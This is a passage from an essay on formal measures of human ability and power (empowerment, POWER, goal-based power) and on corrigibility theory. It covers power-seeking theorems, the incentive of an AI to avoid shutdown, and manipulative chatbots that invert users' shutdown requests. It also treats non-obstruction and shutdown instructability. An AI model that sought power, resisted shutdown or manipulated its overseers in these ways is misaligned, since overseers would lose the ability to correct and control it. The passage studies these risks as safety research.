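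POWER also inherits the assumption that people act optimally. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy has a reader buy the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to conclude that the reader has the power to win the lottery. They therefore define a second version that replaces the best policy for each goal with the best one the agent knows about. In the unreliable hall, this lowers the average for the person who always picks B out of habit from 0.8 to 0.33, which is what they would average if someone had locked them in a single room.

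### Empowerment

Empowerment is a measure that involves no goals. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed it in *Empowerment* (2005) as a general guide for agents with no particular task. One of their inspirations was the board game Othello, in which players do better on average when they have more moves available. Salge, Glackin and Polani, in *Empowerment* (2013), introduce the measure with the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even with no bottle to open.

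Counting moves is not enough, because several moves may have the same result and one move may have several. Empowerment therefore measures how much the agent's choice of action could reveal itself in what the agent later senses. The formula is

𝔈 = max over p(a) of [H(S′) − H(S′ | A)].

Here A is the action, S′ is the later sensor reading, and p(a) is the probability of choosing action a. H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy. H(S′) is the uncertainty about the reading before anyone knows the action, and H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. The difference is the mutual information between the action and the reading. Its maximum over all ways of choosing actions is the channel capacity, a term from the study of noisy telephone lines and radio links.

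When every action has exactly one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable results. Empowerment is therefore log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, in the reliable hall and 1 bit in the locked hall. In the unreliable hall, choosing each room equally often gives H(S′) = 1.58 bits. Because the doors are unreliable, 0.92 bits of uncertainty remain even once the person's choice is known, so empowerment is 1.58 − 0.92 = 0.66 bits.

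The result for the locked hall depends on the person always ending up in a room. If trying C left them standing in the hall, that would be a third distinguishable outcome, and empowerment would be 1.58 bits, the same as in the reliable hall. By this measure, locking the door would take nothing away, because failing to enter C would count as much as entering it. Klyubin and colleagues similarly note that an animal's ability to produce a flash of light in the dark adds to its empowerment whether or not the flash is useful.

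Empowerment also depends on what the agent can perceive. The later paper *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) describes it as measuring the options "available and visible to the organism". Someone who writes a will has a large influence over what happens to their house, but they never perceive the result. A measure of human ability should probably include that influence.

The designer must also choose how far ahead to measure ability. Suppose a guard locks a person in A for five steps and then lets them move freely among the three rooms. The person's empowerment at a horizon of ten steps is 1.58 bits, the same as if they had never been locked in, because empowerment depends only on where they can be at the tenth step. Their POWER for the three room goals with γ at 0.9 is 0.73, between 1 for someone who was free all along and 0.33 for someone locked in for good.

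Turner and colleagues give a related example, which we can picture as a walk through one of two gardens to one of two rooms. A person who wants the left garden and the right-hand room can have both if each garden leads to both rooms, but not if each leads only to the room on its own side. Empowerment is 1 bit in both cases, whether we measure it over the gardens or the rooms. A designer could capture the difference by treating the whole sequence of states as the result, which the original definition of empowerment already allowed.

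### Goal-based power

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, wanted a measure in bits that was about attaining goals. They define a goal g as a set of states in which the person would have what they want. C_g is the probability that the person attains it, discounted for delay. A person's power is then

I = log₂ Σ (C_g)^ζ,

where the sum runs over the goal set and ζ (zeta) is a number greater than 1. If the person can choose freely among k goals and be certain of attaining whichever they choose, I is log₂ k. This gives 1.58 bits for the reliable hall and 1 bit for the locked one. With ζ = 2, the unreliable hall scores log₂(3 × 0.8²), or 0.94 bits.

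Seven axioms determine the formula except for the value of ζ and the unit of measurement. The score must depend only on how many goals have each probability of success, not on which goals they are. It must rise continuously with each probability. If a goal is equally attainable in two situations, that goal must not affect which situation scores higher. Adding an unreachable goal must not change the score. Together, these four axioms imply that the score is an increasing function of a sum with one term for each goal.

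Under the fifth axiom, reliability preference, the score must go up if some probability of success moves from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one. A goal's contribution to the score must therefore grow faster than its probability, so that going from 0.9 to 1 adds more than going from 0 to 0.1. Under the sixth axiom, multiplying every probability by the same factor must not change which situation ranks higher. Only powers of the probability satisfy both axioms, and the exponent ζ must be greater than 1.

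The last axiom is that if two parts of a person's life don't interact, the total score is the sum of their scores. For example, two reliable halls with three rooms each offer nine pairs of rooms, and log₂ 9 is twice log₂ 3. This axiom is why the formula uses a logarithm and why each vase in the earlier example counted for one bit.

Most of these axioms are easy to accept, but reliability preference is not. Suppose a person can reach goals A and B with probability 0.9 each and C with probability 0.3. An assistant makes A and B certain but cuts the chance of reaching C to 0.1. With ζ = 2, the score rises from 0.77 to 1.01 bits, even though a person who wants C is now only a third as likely to get it.

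In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), which presents an earlier version of the theory, Heitzig and Potham explain that they chose ζ > 1 to give an AI system a reason to reduce uncertainty. With ζ = 1, a choice between two certain outcomes would score the same as a choice between two coin tosses with four different outcomes in total. They think the choice between certain outcomes should score higher.

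The axioms don't determine how far above 1 ζ should be. Heitzig and Potham argue for ζ = 2 by symmetry. In a hall that sends people to each of the three rooms with probability 1/3, whatever they choose, chance alone determines where they end up, just as their choice does in the reliable hall. Heitzig and Potham therefore suggest that the two halls' scores should be equally far from zero. This happens only at ζ = 2, when the random hall scores −1.58 bits. Their argument gives no reason to think that the people using the halls would agree.

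### Modelling the person as well as the building

C_g depends on what the person would do if they had goal g, so the formula needs a model of human behaviour. Heitzig and Potham suggest a mixture of habit and imperfect reasoning. The habitual part follows a default policy that reflects social norms. In the reasoning part, the person tends to pick better actions over worse ones, and a parameter β sets how strong that tendency is. The person picks at random when β = 0 and almost always picks the best action when β is very high. The model also includes the person's beliefs about what other people will do.

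Suppose a person in the reliable hall picks the right door eight times in ten and each wrong door once in ten. They reach the room they want as often as someone in the unreliable hall who always picks the right door, and goal-based power is 0.94 bits for both. Empowerment is 1.58 bits in the reliable hall and 0.66 bits in the unreliable one, because it depends on the doors and not on how well the person uses them.

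This affects how many options an assistant should offer. If the person remains one-eighth as likely to pick each wrong door as the right one, adding doors raises the chance of a wrong choice. Goal-based power is 0.94 bits with three rooms, peaks at 1.19 bits with seven and falls to 0.81 bits with twenty. Empowerment would keep rising with every new room. But the peak depends heavily on β, and a mistaken estimate of β could lead an assistant to hide useful options from people who could have handled them.

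Parts of the model may be deliberately unrealistic. In the 2025 version, the modelled person assumes that the AI system will take the worst action it has not ruled out. Heitzig and Potham chose this assumption so that the system would gain by making commitments, since ruling out bad actions lets the modelled person plan with more confidence. A designer who uses the same number to report how much ability people have would need a more accurate model.

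Heitzig and Potham also proved that goal-based power is at least as large as empowerment when ζ = 1, which is just outside the range their axioms allow. The result applies to a single choice when the goals are the individual outcomes and the person always picks the action most likely to bring about the chosen outcome. In the unreliable hall, goal-based power is 1.26 bits and empowerment is 0.66 bits.

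For larger ζ, the proved lower bound is a version of empowerment with a penalty for noise,

max over p(a) of [I(A; S′) − (ζ − 1) H(S′ | A)],

where I(A; S′) is the mutual information. At ζ = 2, this is −0.26 bits in the unreliable hall, far below the goal-based score of 0.94. In the locked hall, where there is no noise, both are 1 bit. The inequality fails for people who make mistakes. At ζ = 1, the fallible person in the reliable hall has 1.26 bits of goal-based power and 1.58 bits of empowerment. So the theorem doesn't allow a designer to raise one quantity and assume that the other will follow.

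### Why the two halls change places

The table gives the scores for the halls, for the fallible person and for someone a guard has locked in A. Average reachability equals average attainable utility here because each goal is to be in one room.

| Situation | Average attainable utility | Empowerment, bits | Goal-based power at ζ = 2, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable hall | 1 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Reliable hall, fallible person | 1 | 1.58 | 0.94 |
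| Locked hall | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |
| Unreliable hall | 0.8 | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| Locked in A | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |

The unreliable hall has the higher average, but the locked hall has more bits on the other two measures, because the formulas treat an 80% success rate differently. The average counts each such goal as 0.8 of a certain one, so three of them total 2.4 and beat two certain goals. Goal-based power squares the rate, so each goal counts as 0.64 and the three total 1.92, just under two. Empowerment depends on how well the result identifies the choice. An observer who finds the person in A can't be sure that the person chose A, and this doubt removes more than half of the 1.58 bits.

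To match two perfect doors, three unreliable ones must each work 67% of the time under the average, about 82% under goal-based power and about 90% under empowerment. If the three doors work 85% of the time, goal-based power therefore ranks them above the two perfect doors, while empowerment ranks them below. The value of ζ matters just as much. The halls tie at about ζ = 1.82, so a designer who picked 1.5, which satisfies all the axioms, would rank the unreliable hall higher.

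Turner and colleagues use the idea of a vote among goals to compare situations without choosing one distribution of goals. In our example, people who want A or B do better in the locked hall, by 0.2 each, and people who want C do better in the unreliable hall, by 0.8. The locked hall wins the vote two to one, even though its average is lower, because the vote ignores how much better or worse each person does.

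If the reason for protecting ability is that nobody knows what a person will want, the average is the best guide, because it is the person's chance of getting what they turn out to want. A measure that ranks the locked hall higher must depend on some other value, such as predictable results from one's choices. People care about this, since it is hard to make promises or plan a day around doors that fail one time in five. But a designer could account for these difficulties directly by adding goals such as keeping an appointment, instead of squaring every probability.

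A designer can keep the logarithm without accepting a strong preference for reliability by setting ζ at or near 1. Goal-based power then still adds up across unconnected parts of a person's life and ranks the halls in the same order as the average does. The designer can also keep the model of human behaviour, which is probably the most useful part of the proposal.

### Confinement and death

Death was the standard example of an objective impact, so a measure of ability should handle it well. All of these formulas give death a low score, but whether they distinguish it from permanent confinement depends on what else the designer includes in them.

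Someone locked in A for good can bring about only one result, so their empowerment is log₂ 1, or 0 bits, the same as a dead person's. Salge and colleagues accept this and describe zero empowerment as equivalent to the agent's death. An agent that maximizes empowerment therefore has a reason to avoid dying, but no reason to prefer life in a comfortable cell, where a person can still think and remember, to death. A real prisoner who can pace, hum or write has many distinguishable results available, but the measure counts them only if the sensor in the model records them.

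Goal-based power depends on which goals are in the goal set. If the only goals are the three rooms, the person in A attains one of them and scores 0 bits, while a dead person attains none. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so death would be infinitely worse than confinement. An AI system using this measure could never accept even a slight risk to anyone's life for any other benefit.

Heitzig and Potham avoid infinities by requiring that every state belong to at least one possible goal. The simplest way to meet this requirement is to count being dead as a goal. The dead person then attains one goal with certainty, just as the prisoner does, and both score log₂ 1 = 0 bits, so death no longer scores lower than imprisonment. Adding a door that kills anyone who uses it would raise the score of the reliable hall from 1.58 to 2 bits, because it offers a fourth goal. Over a longer period,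 an assistant would have to weigh this gain against the ability the person would lose by using the door.

The designer could also satisfy this requirement by keeping "being dead" as a goal and adding "being alive", which a person attains in any room. The prisoner then attains two goals and scores 1 bit, while the dead person still scores 0. With ten goals that require only being alive, such as hearing music or remembering a friend, the prisoner would score log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits. Survival gets special weight to the extent that the designer lists such goals.

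The same is true of the averages. With three room goals, the prisoner scores 0.33 and the dead person 0. If being dead is a fourth goal, both score 0.25. When Turner and colleagues draw each state's reward at random between 0 and 1, a terminal state has a POWER of 0.5, as would a cell the agent could never leave. If every reward function they consider gives reward only in the terminal state, that state has the highest possible POWER.

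These ties concern the very worst situations. For most people, death still means a large drop in measured ability, but the size of the drop depends on how many options the person had. If being dead counts as a goal, someone in the reliable hall loses 1.58 bits by dying, someone in the locked hall loses 1 bit and the prisoner loses nothing. Taken at face value, these numbers imply that the lives of people with few options, including many who are ill, poor or in prison, are less worth protecting. That is a good reason not to use a measure of ability to judge how bad a death is. A designer who wants to protect everyone's life equally has to add that protection separately, as a rule or as a goal with a large weight.

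### Choosing the goals and their weights

The goal set also affects the comparison between the halls. If someone hangs a curtain across C and the designer counts the two halves as separate goals, the locked hall still scores 1 bit. The unreliable hall now offers four goals at 80% each, so its goal-based power rises to 1.36 bits and the ranking reverses. Heitzig and Potham note that some goals may come in many more variations than others, or be much broader, and warn that this leaves the measure open to mistakes and manipulation.

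One remedy is to make every state in the system's model of the world a goal, so that nobody has to draw up a list. Heitzig and Potham suggest this as an alternative, which also simplifies the calculation because the system no longer has to add up a separate list of goals. But the goals then depend on which details the model records. If it records the colour of every book in C and nothing about A, it will have far more states for C, and locking C will count as a very large loss of ability.

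They mainly propose deriving the goals from what large language models have learned about the things people generally want. This requires no data about what a particular person wants, which should reduce the harm from misjudging that person's goals. It would also remove most of the goals that nobody has. But the resulting set would reflect the people whose writing trained the model, and could omit unusual goals. For example, it might include many kinds of career but only one kind of prayer, leaving out goals that the monk in the opening example may have.

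Empowerment has no goal set, but it depends in the same way on the choice of sensor. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of turning a page with the left hand or the right. The two actions have the same result if the sensor records only which page is showing, but different results if it also records the feeling of the hands. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), the sensor is a matrix that selects the parts of the future state that the agent wants to control.

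Which hall gives the person more empowerment depends on the sensor. If the sensor records only whether the person is in C, empowerment is 0 bits in the locked hall and about 0.40 in the unreliable one. If it records only whether they are in A, empowerment is 1 bit in the locked hall and still about 0.40 in the unreliable one. Choosing the sensor therefore means deciding which differences matter to the person.

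A designer can also give goals different weights instead of adding or removing them. Krakovna and colleagues write reachability and attainable utility as members of one family, in which the score is a weighted sum over states or reward functions. In the halls example, only the weight on C affects the ranking. If the weights add up to 1 and C's share is w, the locked hall's average is 1 − w and the unreliable hall's is always 0.8, so the locked hall ranks higher when w is below 0.2. Squaring each probability, as goal-based power does at ζ = 2, raises that threshold to 0.36. The formulas disagree under equal weights because w is then 0.33, which lies between the two thresholds. The curtain raises w to 0.5, above both thresholds, so both formulas rank the unreliable hall higher.

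Unequal weights break the axiom that the score must not depend on which goals are attainable, but they may be necessary. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, point out that an AI system that slightly shifted the planets' orbits over a billion years would move far more mass than one that killed everyone alive, so a measure of impact has to specify what is relevant to humans. A measure of ability would have the same problem if its goal set gave equal weight to every possible arrangement of the planets, since most of the goals would be about orbits.

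Once the weights reflect what people care about, particular values are back in the formula. A designer might give a low weight to goals that involve hurting others, or a high weight to health, speech and family life. These may be good choices, but the designer can't defend them to someone who disagrees by saying that the measure is objective. Heitzig and Potham also worry about wishful thinking, in which a convenient choice of goals or a flattering model of human behaviour makes a system's effects look better than they are. For example, a developer could improve its results by leaving out the goals that its product makes harder to attain.

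The weights could also come from evidence about the person. Heitzig and Potham suggest that a system could start with no information about what someone wants, learn from what they do, and replace the unweighted sum over goals with one weighted by its current beliefs. Depending on how quickly it learns and forgets, the system would fall somewhere between an assistant that serves known wants and one that only protects ability.

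Suppose such a system believes with probability p that the person wants A, and divides the rest equally between B and C. Under the average, the locked hall scores higher than the unreliable one once p passes 0.6. Squaring the probabilities lowers this threshold to 0.28, which is less than the one-in-three chance the system would give A if it knew nothing. A system using the squared version would therefore lock C to repair the other two doors before it had learned anything about the person, and would choose otherwise only if it came to think the person wanted C.

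## Choosing whose ability to protect

The formulas for ability apply to any agent, including the robot in the hall. A switched-off robot can't carry anyone to A, just as a dead person can't walk there. Survival, resources and open doors help with nearly every goal, which is a reason to protect them for people and also to expect an AI system with goals of its own to seek them for itself, perhaps at people's expense.

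For years, writers on AI risk argued informally for this idea, known as instrumental convergence. Turner and colleagues proved a version of it in the paper that introduced POWER, their corrected average of attainable utility.

### Counting the goals that favour staying on

Suppose a robot can take one path to a switch that turns it off for good, or another to a workshop where it can settle at either of two benches. The robot cares only about where it ends up, and there are six ways to assign rewards of 3, 2 and 1 to the three possible endings.

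| Reward for being off | Reward for bench 1 | Reward for bench 2 | Best path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Switch |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Switch |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Workshop |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Workshop |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Workshop |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Workshop |

The workshop is best in four rows and the switch in two because of a symmetry. In either row where the switch is best, swapping the reward for being off with the reward for bench 1 produces a row where the workshop is best. Each reward function that favours the switch therefore has a partner that favours the workshop, so the switch can't be best in more rows than the workshop. Swapping with bench 2 instead gives each reward function that favours the switch a second partner, which makes the ratio two to one.

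Turner and colleagues call the set of all rearrangements of a reward function its orbit. They say that most reward functions favour an action when, in every orbit, at least as many members strictly favour the action as strictly favour the alternative. If the rewards are 1, 1 and 0, for example, one arrangement favours the workshop, none favours the switch, and two are ties, which count for neither side. The result holds for every orbit, so no choice of reward values can reverse it.

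The general theorems consider everything an agent could do after taking an action, instead of benches. Suppose the futures open after one action include a copy of the futures open after another, once some states are relabelled. Under some further conditions, most reward functions then favour the action with more futures. One version holds for every discount factor, but few environments have the exact symmetry it requires. Another concerns agents that maximize average reward over unlimited time, and requires a match only between the places where the agent can end up. Being shut down is usually a single state that the agent can't leave. If the agent could settle in at least two other places, most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown.

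In Pac-Man, walking into a ghost leads to a single "game over" screen, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of endings. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, although few of them resemble the game's real score. In a small environment similar to the fork, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises the guaranteed share of reward functions that favour avoiding shutdown from a half to three-quarters. It suggests that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die at once. This follow-up became a chapter of Turner's dissertation, which extends the results to many non-optimal ways of making decisions.

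Seeking power is not always the best way to reach a goal. Turner and colleagues give an example that we can picture as a house. A robot can go to the parlour and stay there, or take a corridor that leads to the kitchen and the study. The parlour also opens onto the corridor, so going there first keeps all three rooms available. If each room's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, POWER is 3/4 in the parlour and 2/3 in the corridor. But the parlour is a detour for a robot that likes the kitchen or the study best, so going there first is optimal only a third of the time.

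### What the count leaves out

The theorems concern optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. Trained systems are rarely optimal, and they usually see only part of their surroundings. The count also weights every rearrangement equally, although designers try to write good reward functions and are much more likely to produce some rearrangements than others. Turner and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They conjecture that optimal agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but say they have not proved that superintelligent systems would seek power.

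Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that even a sound theorem of this kind would fall far short of showing that AI threatens humanity. The theorems show at most that power would be useful to AI systems. Predicting a catastrophe would require showing that these systems will want power so much that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, for example, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

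Thorstad also objects to the counting itself. Suppose designers replace the off switch with Dreamland, a large network of connected states that the agent can enter but never leave, and where it only counts sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If we accept this, designers could make AI systems safe by telling them about Dreamland. If we instead say that a sensible agent would regard all those states as much the same, then the number of states was never a good guide to what agents would do. As with the curtain across room C, the answer depends on how the analyst divides up the world.

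One could still defend using the theorems by arguing that the world offers more varied outcomes to a running agent than to one that is off. That is plausible, but it is a claim about which differences AI systems will care about, and the symmetry argument can't establish it.

Another of Thorstad's examples concerns how agents acquire their goals. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers describes a possible person who prefers robbery, and adding blackmail and murder to the list describes many more such people. This does not make Thorstad more likely to have become a criminal, because his upbringing did not shuffle his values at random. He thinks that a capable system with reasonably good training data would likewise learn that disempowering humanity is worse than being shut down. His evidence for this is weaker than his criticism of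 the counting. It includes the language model GPT-4o refusing, in a hypothetical conversation, to give everyone tumours in order to speed up cancer research, but answers to hypothetical questions are a poor test of how an agent would act.

Turner has since become a harsh critic of his own results. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), he wrote that he had "misdirected thousands of hours" on the power-seeking theorems, and he called both papers irrelevant counting arguments. His main reason is that reward in modern training controls how strongly each experience changes the network. A network trained this way need not end up pursuing reward, so facts about the best policy for a reward function may reveal little about the network.

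Turner also quotes an argument by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope against counting in general. When researchers train a neural network to add four-digit numbers, almost all the functions that fit the training examples give wrong answers to new sums. Someone who counted those functions would expect the network to fail on new sums, but it learns to add. If the number of possible functions is a bad guide to what training produces, the number of possible goals probably is too.

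Turner's argument does not cover systems that developers deliberately train to act as autonomous agents, and he did not conclude that AI is safe. He worried about people building agents out of language models and giving them large projects. He also thinks the theorems may still be informative about goals that a system represents internally and uses to plan.

*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) reviews some other attempts to connect the theory to trained systems. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar argued that an agent which learns some goal compatible with its training will probably avoid shutdown in new situations, but they had to assume that training produces such a goal. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow studied agents with randomly chosen desires. He found that they are biased towards choices that leave them more choices later, but that the odds of an agent making the choices that promote its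 survival are no better than even.

The theorems are most useful for supporting the claim that if a system plans competently towards a goal that leaves people out, being switched off will usually get in its way. We can't use them to estimate how likely developers are to build such a system. A designer who thinks this is likely enough to guard against still has to decide what to protect.

### From power-seeking to catastrophe

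In *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture*, TurnTrout (2020) proposed an explanation of why badly chosen goals would be dangerous: "Unaligned goals tend to have catastrophe-inducing optimal policies because of power-seeking incentives." An unaligned goal is one whose best policies are not what people want. A catastrophe, as he defines it, is an event that destroys someone's ability to get what they want.

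The conjecture has two parts. The first is that people who keep control over the future can still achieve a good deal, whatever else goes wrong. Turner contrasts them with an imaginary agent that values only universes in which nobody has ever tied a shoe, so a single tied shoe would permanently prevent it from getting anything it values. Human values don't seem to be that fragile, because people can usually make things better in one place after losing something in another. The second part is that an AI system would realistically take control away from people only because it needed that control for its own goal.

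Turner illustrates the conflict with two agents, Ogre and Giant, each rewarded for having as much power as possible. Their reward functions are identical, but they are rivals because Ogre could achieve more if Giant held fewer resources. Telling a system to maximize ability is therefore either a safety measure or a threat, depending on whose ability it is told to maximize.

Turner allows for exceptions. An agent whose best policy is to do nothing is unaligned but harmless. An agent that values human suffering is dangerous for reasons other than power-seeking, and an AI that mismanages a power grid could start a nuclear war without seeking power. Even if unaligned agents tend to cause catastrophes because they seek power, removing that incentive might leave other routes to disaster open. As a reader pointed out, people teleported to the moon would tend to die because they lacked oxygen, but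 supplying it wouldn't necessarily save them.

If the conjecture is roughly right, designers can use it in two ways. The first is to limit how much an AI system changes its own ability, on the theory that a system that gains little power can't take much from anyone. Attainable utility preservation, Turner's method of penalizing such changes, works this way. Its main advantage is that the system needs no model of people or their behavior.

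But the AI's own ability is only a stand-in for the person's. Suppose the robot in the reliable hall has a master key and locks the person in A. The robot can still go anywhere, so its attainable utility for every room is unchanged, while the person's average falls from 1 to 0.33. A penalty that covered only the robot's ability to reach rooms would be zero. The robot might, however, be penalized for giving the person a spare key, if the key let them shut the robot out of places it could previously reach.

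The alternative is to measure the person's ability directly. That ability is what we care about, but measuring it requires a model of how well the person could achieve goals they may never have.

### Non-obstruction

In 2020 Turner proposed a simple condition of this kind, called non-obstruction. Switching on a non-obstructive AI leaves a person no less able to achieve any goal in a given set. Written as a formula, it is

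V_g(on) ≥ V_g(off) for every goal g in the goal set.

V_g(on) is the value the person would attain for goal g if they switched the AI on, and V_g(off) is what they would attain without it. To calculate either, we suppose the person has goal g and follows pol(g), the plan they would adopt for it. The function pol can include human limits, such as ignorance or a habit of choosing B. The AI follows the same policy whatever the person's goal, because it can't observe that goal, but the policy can respond to what the person does.

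Turner explains the condition with a game about pancakes, donuts and dogs. A person decides whether to switch on an AI. If they leave it off, they choose between donuts and dogs. If they switch it on, the AI chooses among pancakes, donuts and dogs, and the game ends. The person can't get pancakes without the AI, so switching it on makes a new outcome possible.

There are six ways to rank the three outcomes without ties. For each policy, the table gives the number of rankings for which switching on the AI is at least as good as leaving it off. The last row is for a modified game in which the person can tell the AI what they want.

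| What the AI does | Rankings not obstructed | Who loses by switching it on |
|---|---|---|
| Always chooses pancakes | 2 of 6 | Anyone who likes donuts or dogs better than pancakes |
| Always chooses donuts | 3 of 6 | Anyone who likes dogs better than donuts |
| Always chooses dogs | 3 of 6 | Anyone who likes donuts better than dogs |
| Asks, then provides what the person wants | 6 of 6 | Nobody |

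The AI that always provides pancakes uses its new ability every time and obstructs the most people. In the first three rows, the person's preferences stop affecting the outcome once the AI is on, so whether they get what they want depends on the designers' guess, which isn't needed in the last row. An AI that handed the choice between donuts and dogs back to the person would also pass, though it would give them no new option.

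Asking people what they want is not enough if the AI influences the answer. Turner gives the example of someone who asks an AI for help buying shoes and ends up with blue ones whatever they wanted at the start. The AI obstructs nearly every preference about shoes, because the result no longer depends on the preference. Non-obstruction detects this kind of manipulation, which counting the available shoes would miss. Like other measures of ability, it still doesn't detect an AI that makes the person want blue shoes in the first place.

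### A person's ability across many goals

Turner also drew the condition as a graph. The horizontal axis lists possible goals, such as making paperclips, promoting human values, painting things blue and torturing people. The height of a line shows the person's attainable utility for each goal. With the AI off, the line is nearly flat, with a slight rise at human values, because people can make some progress towards most goals if they try. Switching the AI on produces a second line, and the AI obstructs the person wherever that line is lower than the first.

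For a mostly harmless AI that specializes in painting, the new line lies a little above the old one for most goals and rises to a high peak at blue paint. In Turner's version, this AI refuses to allow torture, so the line drops steeply at that goal. Strictly speaking, the AI is non-obstructive only if the goal set excludes torture. Someone has to choose to exclude it, and most people would willingly do so.

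A paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that turns everything it can into paperclips, would leave people well able to achieve the goal of having more paperclips but almost unable to achieve any other goal. Turner thinks most optimal policies would affect people's ability in a similar way, but favor a different goal. An AI dictator that perfectly served what people want today would also obstruct most goals, because people could do very little if they changed their minds. How much ability people lose also depends on how capable they are. If they were as capable as the paperclip maximizer, they could work around it and might lose hardly any.

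An empowering AI raises the line across the whole range of goals. For instance, it might give someone a lot of money and then shut down. It need not be corrigible, meaning willing to let people correct it or switch it off without manipulating them. Turner thinks people want corrigible systems mainly because correction keeps the line from collapsing. An AI that raised the line without being corrigible would be just as good, but it would be hard to be sure in advance that it would do so, so he still recommends building corrigible systems.

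### What would happen with the AI off

One critic argued that the line for "off" would not be flat. If people didn't switch on this AI, they would probably build or become some other powerful optimizer, and they might aim it at the wrong target. The critic imagined this accidentally creating a utopia for enthusiasts of 1980s hairstyles. The "off" line would then have a tall spike at the enthusiasts' goals, and a non-obstructive AI would have to match it. The AI might even have to lock in the hairstyle utopia early, before anyone could regret it, because delay would leave the enthusiasts worse off than they would have been without the AI.

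The underlying problem is that non-obstruction allows only changes that make nobody worse off for any goal. It would allow a change that gains 1 for a single goal and leaves the rest as they were, but not one that loses 1 for that goal and gains 10 for each of the others. It also rules out replacing the locked hall with the unreliable one, because people who want A or B would lose a little, even though the average would rise.

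The condition could stop an AI from giving useful advice. Suppose a person can't yet tell whether they want P or Q, and their current plan works perfectly for Q but only 40% as well as possible for P. The AI knows a plan that works 99% as well for Q and much better for P. The person would want to hear about it, but telling them would slightly reduce how well they could achieve Q.

Turner agreed that people should hope for better than matching every spike, and said that an AI could be broadly empowering. He disagreed that the default line would be so uneven, because each point on it represents a case in which the person is pursuing the goal at that point. He also said he had meant non-obstruction as a way to understand why people want corrigible systems, not as a rule for an AI to follow. He compared using it to build such a system to using Kepler's laws to get to the moon.

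The two of them agreed that a small margin would handle the likely cases. For example, the person might need to keep at least 98% of what they could have attained for each goal without the AI. That margin would permit the advice about P and Q, and probably a long period of reflection before anyone settled the future. It would still forbid the unreliable hall, where two goals lose 20%.

Turner and the critic disagreed about pol. The critic thought people could fail disastrously at their goals, and that a designer who assumed otherwise would get no useful guarantee. For instance, if an AI put a difficult puzzle on every door in the hall, a perfect solver would lose nothing, but a real person might be unable to go anywhere. Turner thought an analysis of why corrigibility is valuable could reasonably assume fairly competent people. That may be so, but training a system on the measure requires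 a realistic pol, and nobody has one for every goal a person might have.

The comparison with "off" has other problems. If people would respond to a failed start by rebooting the same AI, then "off" contains another copy of "on", and that copy has its own "off". Turner's answer was to imagine what the designers could do by their own efforts in a limited time, such as a month. Another problem is that a bad enough default makes any AI look good by comparison. If another system would soon kill everyone, an AI that killed them first would count as non-obstructive. In a milder case, if someone else were about to lock the person in A, an AI that locked only C would pass easily.

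### Shutdown and staying in control

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, put non-obstruction into a formal model of shutdown and changed the comparison. They ask whether the person does at least as well as they would if the AI shut down after it had already begun to act. In their model, the AI acts, the person decides whether to request shutdown, the AI responds, and the person receives some utility U, with 0 as the neutral level. H = 0 means that the person requests shutdown, and S = 0 means that the AI shuts down. They define three conditions:

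- The AI is obedient if it always shuts down on request, or P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. The "do" means that this must hold even if someone makes the request in a situation where the person normally wouldn't.
- The person is vigilant if they request shutdown whenever, given what they can see, they should expect to do better with the AI shut down.
- The AI is cautious if shutting it down would leave the person with an expected utility of at least 0.

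If an AI is obedient and cautious and ensures that the person is vigilant, the person's expected utility will be at least 0. Carey and Everitt call such an AI shutdown instructable and treat this property as a version of corrigibility.

They also proved that an AI is non-obstructive if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance, provided we consider only changes in the person's values and behaviour that don't make them less vigilant. The "if" part holds because a vigilant person asks for shutdown whenever continuing would be worse, and an obedient AI complies, so the person never does worse than they would with shutdown. For the converse, suppose the AI might disobey in some rare situation. We can then construct a person for whom that situation is so bad that they would have been better off shutting the AI down.

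This equivalence omits caution, which leaves a loophole. Suppose an AI takes over so much of a person's life that keeping it running has a utility of −5 and shutting it down has a utility of −10. A vigilant person would keep it running, and it would count as non-obstructive in Carey and Everitt's sense. If life without the AI would have had a utility of 0, Turner's version would rule this AI out, because it compares −5 with never having switched the AI on. The caution condition also rules it out. A designer who compares the AI with shutdown therefore needs a separate rule against the AI becoming indispensable.

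Carey and Everitt also show that an AI can get the right result without leaving people in control. Their example is a chatbot that some users value and others would be better off without. One version doesn't manipulate anyone and shuts down when asked. Another tricks users into asking for the opposite of what they want, then does the opposite of what they ask. The two reversals cancel out, so it still shuts down for exactly the right users. But the manipulative version obstructs users whose values differ from those it expected. If a user's only wish is for the chatbot to obey, it gives them a utility of −1, compared with 0 if it had shut down.

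Shutdown instructability does not rule out all manipulation. An AI could cure cancer and also manipulate people into giving it more computing power, and a vigilant person would keep it running because the cure outweighed the manipulation. Vigilance and caution also depend on the person's true utility function. A designer who knew that function could train the AI to maximize it and would need instructions much less. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations, such as having AI systems debate the merits of a plan in front of the person, or using attainable utility preservation to encourage caution. They acknowledge that existing methods may not guarantee vigilance.

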